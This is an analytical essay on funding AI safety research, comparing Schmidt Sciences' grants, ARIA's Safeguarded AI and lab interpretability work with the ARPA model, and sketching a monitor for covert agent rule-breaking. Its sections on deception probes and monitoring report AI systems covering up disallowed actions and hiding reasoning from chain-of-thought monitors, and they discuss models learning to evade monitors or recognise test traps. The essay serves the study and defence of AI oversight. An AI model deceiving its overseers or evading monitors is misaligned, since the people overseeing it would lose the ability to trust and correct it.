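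The main 2026 call was more ambitious. Its agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, has three aims. The first is to understand and forecast misalignment, in which an AI system reliably steers towards something its developers did not intend. The second is to develop better tests and to find training methods whose effects last when conditions change. The third is to find ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and to manage the risks that arise when many AI systems interact.

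Under the agenda, a good test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it claims to measure, and predictive validity, meaning that its score predicts what will happen in real use. A written driving test might measure knowledge of the rules well but predict accidents badly. Schmidt Sciences warns applicants that it often rejects proposals for new tests that lack a credible argument for their validity. It also expects applicants to state what people would learn if the project failed, a question that Leap should have asked about its autism programme.

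Schmidt Sciences runs the latest call, a joint one with the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, Google.org (Google's philanthropic arm), and ARIA. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* describes it as a $10 million fund. The foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* explains that companies and individuals increasingly send AI agents to deal with one another. Each agent might behave well alone, but two agents that set prices for rival shops could end up keeping prices high without being told to.

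| Call | Size of award | Length | Help with computing and models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing language models (announced February 2025) | About $370,000 on average | – | Computing from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; access to OpenAI's models | 27 projects |
| Reasoning models (spring 2025) | Up to $500,000 | 12–18 months | The same | 20 projects |
| Science of Trustworthy AI (May 2026) | Up to $1m, or $1m to $5m and above | 1–3 years | Computing or money for it; credits for several labs' models; software engineers | Decisions due summer 2026 |
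| Interpretability pilot (May 2026) | $300,000–$1m | 1–3 years | Computing or money for it | Decisions due summer 2026 |
| Interacting agents (August 2026) | Up to $300,000, or $300,000–$1m | 1–2 years | – | Decisions due autumn 2026 |

The early awards were too small, and later ones have been larger. The first two calls funded 47 projects with at most about $20 million, an average of roughly $425,000. Leap's autism programme has $50 million for 14 lead scientists, an average of about $3.6 million, though over a longer period.

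### What would count as catching a lie

The interpretability pilot has the most specific question of the five. Schmidt Sciences wants tools that detect deceptive behaviour in language models and tools that prevent it. It counts a model as deceptive when its words or actions conflict with the facts as the model encodes them.

Suppose a model tells a patient that the maximum dose of a drug is 40 milligrams when it is really 20. The model is mistaken if it also encodes the maximum internally as 40, but it is deceiving the patient if it encodes 20. The answer is the same in both cases, which is why the foundation wants researchers to examine the model's internals.

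Researchers usually try to detect deception with a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's activations, which are the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. To build a probe, they collect many statements that they know to be honest or deceptive, record the activations for each one, and fit the formula to separate the two groups. They can then apply it to new answers. The foundation considers this the best current method, but says that nobody yet has a detector that works on every kind of deception.

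A successful tool has to beat methods that do not use the model's weights. The obvious comparison is a second AI model that reads the conversation and looks for lies. If that model catches 70% of the lies, a probe of the first model's internals with the same number of false alarms adds almost nothing if it catches 72%, but is worth the trouble if it catches 90%.

The tool also has to work in realistic situations that differ from the ones it was built on. For example, a probe trained on lies about geography might classify 90% of new geography answers correctly but only 55% of answers about computer code, where guessing would get 50%. Such a probe has probably learned something about geography questions and very little about lying.

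The hardest part is establishing what a model represents as true, because nobody can look it up. Researchers can ask it a question neutrally, ask again in a situation that rewards a misleading answer, and treat a switch from a right answer to a wrong one as deception. But a probe trained on such cases might learn to recognise the incentive instead of the lie. To rule this out, researchers would need to include cases in which the model stays honest under the same incentive.

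The question is well posed, and the foundation deserves credit for also welcoming evidence that ordinary training consistently beats interpretability at making models truthful. But the foundation doesn't specify a common set of test cases, how much better interpretability must do, or a deadline. Its list of deceptive behaviours includes flattery, overconfidence, leaving out relevant facts and tampering with evidence. If one team succeeded on flattery and another failed on tampering, their scores would not be comparable. Leap left the same gap in its 1kD programme when it promised a 20% improvement without choosing the test.

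### Three projects and the results they need

Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists the 47 projects by title. In September 2026 it gave no findings or award sizes, and it did not show which tools a frontier lab or government had adopted. In the introduction to its *2025 Impact Report*, the foundation describes the report as a snapshot, "not a comprehensive accounting". To find out what the grants produced, an outsider has to start from the titles and look for papers one project at a time. Three of the projects show what a convincing result would need to look like.

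Atlas Wang, an engineering professor at the University of Texas at Austin, is working on "unlearning", which means removing dangerous or private knowledge from a trained model. A developer might train a model not to explain how to make a dangerous virus, and confirm that the instructions no longer appear in its answers. But a reasoning model may still write them out in the steps before its answer. UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* describes a plan to remove the material from both the steps and the answer, but reports no results. A convincing test would search both, then try to recover the material by rewording the question or briefly retraining the model. The second step is needed because a model may retain knowledge that it no longer writes down.

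Bengio's first-round project is to build a guardrail from a language model, as a step towards what he calls a "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. When a more capable AI agent proposed an action, the guardrail would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if the chance was too high. Whether this works depends on how accurate the estimates are. If the guardrail lets through 100,000 actions, each with an estimated risk of one in 1,000 or less, no more than about 100 should cause harm. If 1,000 do, it is underestimating the risk at least tenfold.

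Bengio also has some influence over what a government funds, because he sits on the advisory board that guides the strategy of the Alignment Project, a fund for AI safety research run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Schmidt Sciences joined the fund in July 2025. AISI has since announced the fund's first 60 grants and put total support at £27 million. Bengio's seat on the board suggests that AISI values his advice, but it is not evidence that anyone uses the guardrail.

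Another first-round project is called "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents", after the engineers' term for a system that works 99.999% of the time. Agents struggle to meet that standard because they take many steps. If a task has 50 steps and each goes right 99.9% of the time, the agent completes only about 95% of such tasks without an error. Reaching five nines for the whole task would require each step to fail no more than about once in five million attempts.

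Proving that an agent is this reliable also takes a lot of testing. Testers would have to run about 300,000 tasks without a failure to be 95% confident that the agent fails less than once in 100,000. A way to estimate rare failures with less testing would therefore be valuable, and the foundation asks for one in its 2026 agenda.

### How much of this is ARPA-style?

| Part of the model | At Schmidt Sciences | At DARPA or Wellcome Leap |
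|---|---|---|
| Goal | Published questions, without target numbers or dates | A testable target with a deadline |
| Choosing teams | Staff and outside reviewers apply published criteria | The programme manager decides |
| Go/no-go decisions | Large projects receive one year's money at a time | The manager judges results against milestones |
| Moving money | The foundation can decline to renew | The manager can give a stalled team's budget to another |
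| Combining results | Yearly meetings; perhaps some grouped projects | The manager fits the teams' work together |
| Ownership | Usually a gift; the recipient keeps all rights | A contract, with some rights for the funder |

Schmidt Sciences comes closest to the ARPA model in how it pays grantees. It funds large multi-year projects as a series of one-year gifts, according to its answers to applicants for the joint call, which the Cooperative AI Foundation reproduced. Later years are "not assured" and depend on progress towards the team's own goals, so on paper the foundation makes a go/no-go decision every year.

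It is hard to tell how strictly Schmidt Sciences staff judge renewals, because the foundation has not published how often it has declined to renew a project. Universities in some places can't hire a researcher for three years on one year's funding, and in those cases the foundation may pay several years in advance, which gives up much of its leverage. It also tells applicants to the interpretability pilot that meetings with staff about their progress are "not evaluative". That should make researchers more willing to admit that something has gone wrong, but staff also need to know which projects have failed.

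The programme is weaker at integrating its projects. Three of the 20 projects on reasoning models have "faithfulness" in their titles, meaning they study whether a chain of thought reflects how a model reached its answer. A programme manager would have made all three teams test the same models on the same questions, as the Simons Foundation's physicists did with the Hubbard model. Schmidt Sciences brings its researchers together once a year, which helps, but the 2025 call did not require a common test. For the part of its 2026 agenda on supervising very capable systems, Schmidt Sciences says it is considering grouping projects to make faster progress, which would be a step towards a directed programme.

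Staff time may limit how closely Schmidt Sciences can manage the programme. Following 47 projects closely enough to move money between them would be a full-time job for several people, and Ryan Gajarawala, who works on the safety programme, also runs AI2050 (Schmidt Sciences, *Ryan Gajarawala*).

Schmidt Sciences runs a themed grant programme with some ARPA features, and it has become more directed over time. In 2025 the foundation asked scientists to name the most important problem. A year later, in its interpretability pilot, it chose the problem itself and specified the rival methods to beat. To become fully ARPA-style, the programme could test all the pilot's teams on the same hidden cases after a year and move money to those whose tools beat the rival methods. The foundation could also decide, before seeing any results, what would count as the "meaningful progress" that leads to a larger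 investment.

### The reasons for the design, and a critic

Schmidt Sciences argues that the frontier labs do most of the safety research on the largest models but have little commercial reason to fund basic work that would benefit everyone. Universities have the expertise but lack the money and computing power. If the aim is to draw more academics into a young field, many modest grants make sense, because a fifty-million-dollar programme would have reached far fewer of them. Feldman writes in the impact report that science does best when researchers are "trusted to pursue questions that matter".

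That trust has gone partly to people who already had plenty of support. Schmidt Futures looked for talent with short track records, but in the 2025 call an applicant's track record counted in their favour, and the first round's announcement named Bengio, Narayanan and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon first. Famous scientists bring attention to a neglected subject, but they are also the people most likely to have found the money elsewhere.

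The safety programme seems to have attracted little published criticism, but a similar scheme has been criticised. In *Oh Laude-y!*, Bak-Coleman (2026) attacks the Laude Institute, founded by a venture capitalist, for giving eight teams $250,000 each and six months to compete for a $10 million round. He calls this running science "like a startup accelerator" and complains that the topics favour what industry wants.

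The first complaint applies only weakly to Schmidt Sciences. Its pilots can also lead to more funding, which gives researchers a reason to present their results as promising, but the pilots last at least a year and the teams don't compete at a final event.

The complaint about industry is harder to dismiss. OpenAI provided access to its models for the first two calls while Kolter, a grant recipient, sat on its board, as Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program* notes. Google DeepMind is helping to pay for the latest call. Schmidt Sciences has also contributed to a safety fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed that fund too, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Those four companies founded the Forum, which now manages the fund itself.

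None of this shows that a company has influenced a result, and academics need some cooperation from AI companies to study the most capable models. But a lab that dislikes a finding could withdraw its credits. The foundation reduced this risk in 2026 by offering credits from several labs and money for computing. Interpretability teams depend least on the labs, because credits let them query a model but not see its activations. They will have to work mostly on models whose weights anyone can download, then test whether their tools also work on the labs' own models.

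## Where AI safety differs from health, and which parts of the model still fit

Health ministries count stillbirths, so in 2036 outsiders should be able to see whether Wellcome Leap and the Gates Foundation halved them in the countries they chose. Nobody will be able to count the AI disasters that a safety programme prevented. If no disaster happens, the research may have helped, or the danger may never have been real. So a programme manager in AI safety has to aim at an intermediate goal, and could reach it without making anyone safer.

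The ARPA model may not transfer to AI safety for other reasons too. AI models improve so quickly that a three-year goal can go out of date in its first year. A few frontier labs control the best models, hold the data on how people use them, and hire the researchers a programme would need. Some safety research also makes models more capable.

### Counting stillbirths and counting disasters

Developers mostly check a model's safety by asking it a large set of questions and counting the bad answers. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding plan of a British government programme, explains that a bad answer proves there is a problem, but finding none is only weak evidence about how the model would answer other questions.

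People who want to misuse a model make this worse, because they search for the exceptions. Suppose a filter lets through one in every 10,000 phrasings of a dangerous request. A test with 1,000 phrasings would find no failures about 90% of the time. Someone who used software to try 10,000 phrasings would have a 63% chance of getting through, and with 50,000 the chance would be over 99%. A manager who pays teams to improve the score on the smaller test may raise the score without reducing the danger.

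Some safety tasks have good tests, though. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The bounty pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they find. The goal covered filters against chemical and biological weapons, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met it on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. This is a good kind of test because it compares the system with real people trying to win money, so no one can pass it by memorising a list of questions. Its weakness is that Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged whether its own findings were "more substantial".

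Health was also harder to measure than the contrast with AI safety suggests, as Wellcome Leap's 1kD and In Utero programmes showed. During a three-year programme, researchers in both fields have to rely on proxies for the outcomes they care about.

Health and AI safety differ mainly in how well researchers can check a test once they have developed it. They can compare a blood test taken at 12 weeks of pregnancy with what happens in the pregnancy within months, and drop the test if it fails. A test of whether a model would turn on its overseers in an emergency can be checked only against smaller incidents, which are now happening. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. A funder could ask whether its programme's test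 would have given warning of those incidents. A test that would have done so might still miss a worse incident, but this check is much better than none.

### Goals that go out of date

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. When Epoch launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The rise took 14 months, or 39% of the length of a three-year programme. A manager who had set out in July 2025 to reach 50% by 2028 would have spent half the programme funding work on a goal that a commercially available model had already met.

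FrontierMath measures ability, but safety goals more often go out of date because a method that works on old models stops working on new ones. Reading a reasoning model's chain of thought may be one such method. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written steps harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. A programme that spent 2025 to 2028 perfecting ways to read those steps might finish just as they stopped being informative. FORM doesn't face this risk, because babies' guts will work the same way in 2028 as they did in 2025.

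A manager can partly solve this by setting the goal relative to the best alternative, for example to miss half as many attacks as the best existing filter. That target gets harder as filters improve, so nobody can meet it by waiting. But without a fixed target, an ARPA-style programme is harder to judge.

### Safeguarded AI, the closest real test

Britain's ARIA has already tried to run a directed AI safety programme through these changes. It gave the programme, Safeguarded AI, £59 million over four years (ARIA, 2024). The first programme manager, David Dalrymple, wanted powerful AI to come with the sort of engineering guarantees people expect from critical infrastructure.

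The idea was a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only if there is a proof that it will stay within agreed limits. People and AI models would first write a mathematical description of the setting, such as an electricity grid, and a numerical safety rule. One of Dalrymple's examples is a chance below one in 10,000 that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Another AI model would then search for a proof that the controller obeys the rule in every situation the description allows. A small, simple program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the model that found it.

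Such a proof is only as good as the description. If the description leaves out ice on power lines, a controller with a valid proof can still fail in an ice storm. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the description.

The goal was for an AI system in at least one field to beat existing operations on both performance and robustness by the end of the programme, in a use that would be worth billions of pounds if everyone adopted it. Dalrymple also learned to involve users earlier than the Gates Foundation did. After feedback on the first draft, ARIA moved its call for people who would use the tools from last to second, so that their needs could shape the rest.

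| Part | Original plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | A shared language for describing real systems, and software to check proofs; first call £3.5m | Grew, with the £18m meant for machine learning; fully funded by May 2026 |
| Machine learning | £18m for one nonprofit to develop AI that comes with proofs | ARIA cancelled it in late 2025, before the award |
| Applications | Small projects, then two to four full teams in fields such as energy | ARIA cancelled the second phase and put £20m into cybersecurity |

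ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals issued in June with a deadline of 1 October, described the £18 million grant. ARIA had already paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals. As the deadline approached, Dalrymple thought ARIA would more likely than not fund none of them, because the labs' general models would soon be able to do much of the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls telling this to the agency's chief technology officer, who replied, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed in a single call.

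The ARPA model worked well here. The manager saw that the premise had failed and superiors backed the decision at once, so ARIA kept about 30% of the programme's budget for something else. The applicants lost months of work, but a committee that had approved the call might well have felt obliged to award the money.

The second change was more fundamental. Dalrymple had hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. That required a method they could adopt in under 15 years while still getting more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. It also assumed that the riskiest models might stay out of general use. ARIA now says that progress has falsified that hypothesis. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann explained that international agreement on gatekeepers in time had also become less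 likely. Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, has taken over from Dalrymple, who is now its technical adviser.

None of the planned demonstrations could have tested that political step, since a proved controller for an electricity grid is little evidence of whether rival companies will accept limits on their best models. The step resembles refrigeration in the Gates Foundation's vaccine programme, a last step that all the teams depended on but none could fix.

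The new plan is to make society harder to damage, starting with software. DARPA had shown that this could work in its HACMS programme, whose manager, Kathleen Fisher, now runs ARIA. Formally verified software withstood determined attackers, even on a helicopter with a crew. But verification used to take a great deal of labour. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA's cybersecurity call, puts the work of verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, at about 27 person-years, or about 340 lines per person per year. AI models can now do much of this work. Bursuc and colleagues gave models 12,504 specifications, and the models produced verified programs for 82% of those in one programming language and 27% of those in another.

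ARIA's new teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify a component for six weeks, an independent "red team" attacks it for one, and in the last week the teams study the results and choose a harder target with ARIA. The programme's team says in SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that the cycles let the programme's ambition keep pace with what AI can do. The projects must end by November 2027, leaving time for about seven cycles. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs. If a team does nothing to get a component into use within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can reassign the commercial rights, much as Leap can.

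By October 2026, the home page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme listed eight cybersecurity projects, from containing AI agents to protecting the code in Android devices. ARIA had expected to fund three to six building teams at £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. Eight awards of that size would use up the whole £20 million budget and leave nothing for the red team, so either the awards are smaller or the budget has grown. The programme's funding page was still inviting applications in November. The first cycle should have ended in late October, but no red-team report appears to be public, so it is too early to say whether the new plan works.

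The original plan specified what the finished system had to beat. Ammann instead defines success as "credible proof points" and promises to keep resetting what counts as ambitious. A manager who resets the target every eight weeks can't easily fail. The red team is the main protection against this, because its reports will show whether each component held up.

The subject has also moved, and most of this work now protects software from attackers who use AI instead of making AI systems behave as intended. ARIA's stated reason, the speed of AI progress, is convincing. Still, it is much easier to measure whether a red team broke in than whether an AI system is trustworthy, so other managers under pressure to show results will probably drift the same way, just as the Gates Foundation's board drifted towards problems that scientists already partly understood.

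### The labs have shortened their own horizons

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. For years it had tried to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within six to 18 months, along with new basic research on how models think. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the company needed help with current problems, such as finding out why a model had misbehaved.

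Google DeepMind's team had announced much the same change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues, describes a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems the team could help solve directly, with experiments to measure progress. A funder that had started a programme in 2024 to give the labs a complete reverse-engineering method by 2027 would have lost two of its most likely users before the programme ended.

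Some people would draw the opposite lesson. If the labs are concentrating on the next 18 months, a philanthropy could do more good by funding the longer-term work they have left undone. FreakTakes recommends that AI's new donors copy Warren Weaver and back a very young field for many years, even though its goals are often hard to measure. Many key experiments in molecular biology failed or barely worked in the first five years of Weaver's programme, and 15 years in, the physicist Leo Szilard was still wondering whether the field was too risky to enter.

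Whether long, patient funding would work in AI safety depends on how long the findings stay useful. Heredity worked the same way in 1953 as in 1933, so even slow research on it kept its value. A detailed map of one AI model loses much of its value when the next model replaces it, but a general law of how networks learn, which the Simons Foundation's physicists are looking for, should keep its value. Patient funding suits the search for such laws. A programme with milestones should stick to questions that it can answer before the models change.

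### Five customers instead of five thousand

The adoption gap can be much narrower in AI safety than in health. A new pregnancy test has to win over regulators and thousands of clinics, while a tool for monitoring AI agents might need only about five customers, and a lab can install it without anybody's approval. Anthropic already runs monitors based on its interpretability team's tools, though it doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

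But with so few customers, each refusal matters more, and the customers are also competitors. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page has posts on using language models to verify software at a much larger scale and on "provable inference", and ARIA is seeking teams to verify software and secure the systems that run AI models. So ARIA may be paying for some results that a lab would have published anyway.

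The labs also set the going rate for talent. ARIA expects its cybersecurity teams to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. A team that spent the full amount in all seven cycles would have between £1.1 million and £2.1 million of a standard award left for everything else, or at least £275,000 per person over 15 months. The lead investigators in the Simons Foundation's collaboration on learning get far less. A donor who pays academic rates for AI safety work will mostly get people the labs haven't tried to hire, or the few who would turn the labs down.

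Some safety results also help the labs build more capable models. In 2024 Dalrymple warned that success in the machine learning part of Safeguarded AI would "substantially facilitate AI misuse", and planned to keep most of that work secret. In late 2025 Dalrymple welcomed the idea that labs would train new models on the programme's open tools. Such training makes sense because a proof checker accepts an answer only if it is correct in every case, so a model can't pass by cheating on a few examples. But a model that has learned to satisfy a proof checker will probably be better at other hard reasoning too. A funder has to judge this project by project, and it helps to ask whether a lab's product team would have paid for the result anyway.

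Outsiders depend on the labs less than this implies, because they can study open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best public closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a larger gap in cybersecurity. A team can inspect a downloaded model's internals, retrain it and break it without asking permission. Working on a model six months out of date is a much smaller compromise than starting with mice, as medical researchers usually do. But it won't reveal problems that first appear in the newest models, including unreleased ones.

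The labs have also begun to give outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) described agreements with METR and three other organisations, under which OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. People with this access could check whether a tool that worked on a downloaded model also works on a lab's own models, but they can't make the lab use it.

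Government institutes are better customers for safety tests than labs are, because a lab that adopts a harder test makes its next launch more difficult, while a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute wants to find problems. The institute already runs cybersecurity tests on Anthropic's models. A programme should therefore give its tools to the labs and its tests to the institutes. An institute still needs a lab's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and its priorities can change with the government.

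### Rewriting a Leap-style goal

A funder might start with a question in Leap's style, "What if AI agents could never hide what they do?", and aim to detect 80% of covert rule-breaking within three years, for $50 million. This goal has the same faults as 1kD's, since the funder hasn't specified which agents, which rules, or how many false alarms are acceptable. The hypothetical programme below takes two years and costs $30 million.

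The manager should promise a tool, because no programme can promise that agents will behave. The tool is a monitor that reads an agent's internal activations while the agent works. On a model its builders have never used, the monitor must catch at least 80% of covert rule-breaking and raise a false alarm on at most one in 1,000 honest tasks. It must also miss at most half as many cases as the best monitor that reads only what the agent writes. If that text-only monitor improves to catch 90%, the new one must catch 95%.

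The limit on false alarms determines whether anyone will use the monitor. Suppose a lab's agents do 100,000 tasks a day and covertly break rules in ten of them. The monitor would catch eight of the ten and raise about 100 false alarms. At ten minutes each, checking the false alarms would take two or three people. If the monitor raised one false alarm per 100 tasks, checking them would take about 21 people, and a lab would soon switch it off.

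An independent team would write the test and keep it secret, as ARIA's red team keeps its attacks separate from the builders. The testers would set traps, such as a password file that would make the agent's task easier but that its instructions forbid it to open. The computer's logs would show whether the agent opened the file, so the testers wouldn't have to guess what it was thinking. They would collect 400 cases of rule-breaking and 10,000 honest tasks. With 400 cases, a measured catch rate of 80% is accurate to within about four percentage points. They could accept at most four false alarms in the 10,000 honest tasks and still be 95% confident that the monitor meets the limit. Half the kinds of trap would appear only in the secret test. After each use, the testers would publish the test and write a new one for a newer model.

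Eight teams would get $750,000 each for the first six months, working on a downloadable model. The decision to continue would depend on whether reading the activations adds anything to reading the agent's words. If the best monitor without access to the activations misses 200 of the 400 cases, a team would have to miss no more than 150, with the same number of false alarms. Luck alone would produce a gap that size less than once in 1,000 tries. Up to four teams would then share $16 million over the next 18 months. If none passed, the funder would stop after spending about a quarter of the budget, including the cost of the first test.

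Go/no-go decisions suit much of AI safety better than they suit health. Testing a monitor takes only days of computing, so a go/no-go decision on one gives the manager far more information than 1kD's one-year review could.

The named adopter would be the monitoring team at one frontier lab, which would sign an agreement before the programme began. If a monitor met the target, the lab would run it on its own agents for three months, recording the alarms without acting on them, and publish how it compared with the monitor already in use. The researchers would send their code to the lab so that the lab wouldn't have to share its model. An outside assessor already working there could confirm the scores. The lab would promise not to train its models against the monitor, since a model might learn to avoid setting off the alarm instead of avoiding the behaviour. A government institute would receive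 the tests, which would still be useful if the lab backed out. Of the remaining $8 million, $5 million would pay for the testers and $3 million for this trial.

The funder would also write down in advance when the goal could change. Every six months the manager would compare the target with the best tools available, and if one of them had reached it, the manager would raise the target or close the programme. If agents started working in a way that made the traps meaningless, the testers would replace the traps. A manager who lowered a target after seeing results would have to record the old one as missed. Each former goal would stay public, with its date and the reason for the change, as in Anthropic's archive of its safety goals. Leap, by contrast, rewrote FORM's target without explaining why.

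The weakest part of this design is that the testers stage the rule-breaking. An agent may recognise a trap and behave well, or a future model may do something that no tester imagined. The testers could rebuild incidents that the labs have reported, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. A monitor that passed would be worth installing, but passing wouldn't justify giving an agent more freedom.

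### What transfers

| Part of the model | Does it fit AI safety? | Why, or with what change |
|---|---|---|
| A manager with real authority | Yes | ARIA stopped an £18m award after a few conversations |
| Go/no-go decisions and contracts the funder can end | Yes | Many tests take days, so decisions can come sooner than in health |
| Seedlings | Yes | A small team can try an idea on a downloadable model |
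| A numerical target | With changes | Compare with the best alternative, on a secret test that someone else writes |
| A three-year programme | With changes | About two years, with a review every six months |
| Choosing teams without a panel | With changes | Declare ties to labs, which employ, fund or supply many of the candidates |
| Transition | With changes | Agree it before the start; tools go to labs and tests to institutes |
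| Letting performers publish and sell their results | With changes | First decide whether a result would make models more dangerous |
| A target that stays the same throughout | No | Models change too much in three years |
| One rich customer, like the Pentagon | No | Labs can build their own tools, and institutes mostly test |
| A final count that shows whether the work succeeded | No | Nobody can count disasters that didn't happen |

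The Pentagon row is the most debatable. Governments buy a great deal of AI, and if one refused to buy agents without an approved monitor, it would quickly create demand for safety tools. A philanthropy can't make that happen by itself, so planning a programme around it would be unwise.

ARIA also shows that some of a manager's decisions need to be public. ARIA's *Funded projects* page labels at least seven theory projects "closed", which could mean that they finished or that ARIA stopped them. If outsiders can't tell which, they can't judge whether the manager is using the power to stop weak work, and that power is a large part of the case for having a manager.

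DARPA's rule that managers leave after a few years needs more care in AI safety, because a manager's most likely next employer is a frontier lab, possibly the one that agreed to adopt the programme's results. The funder could have someone else negotiate with the lab and choose the winning tool, and could ask the manager to wait a year before joining the lab. The wait would put off some good candidates, and the funder would probably have to pay the manager for that year.
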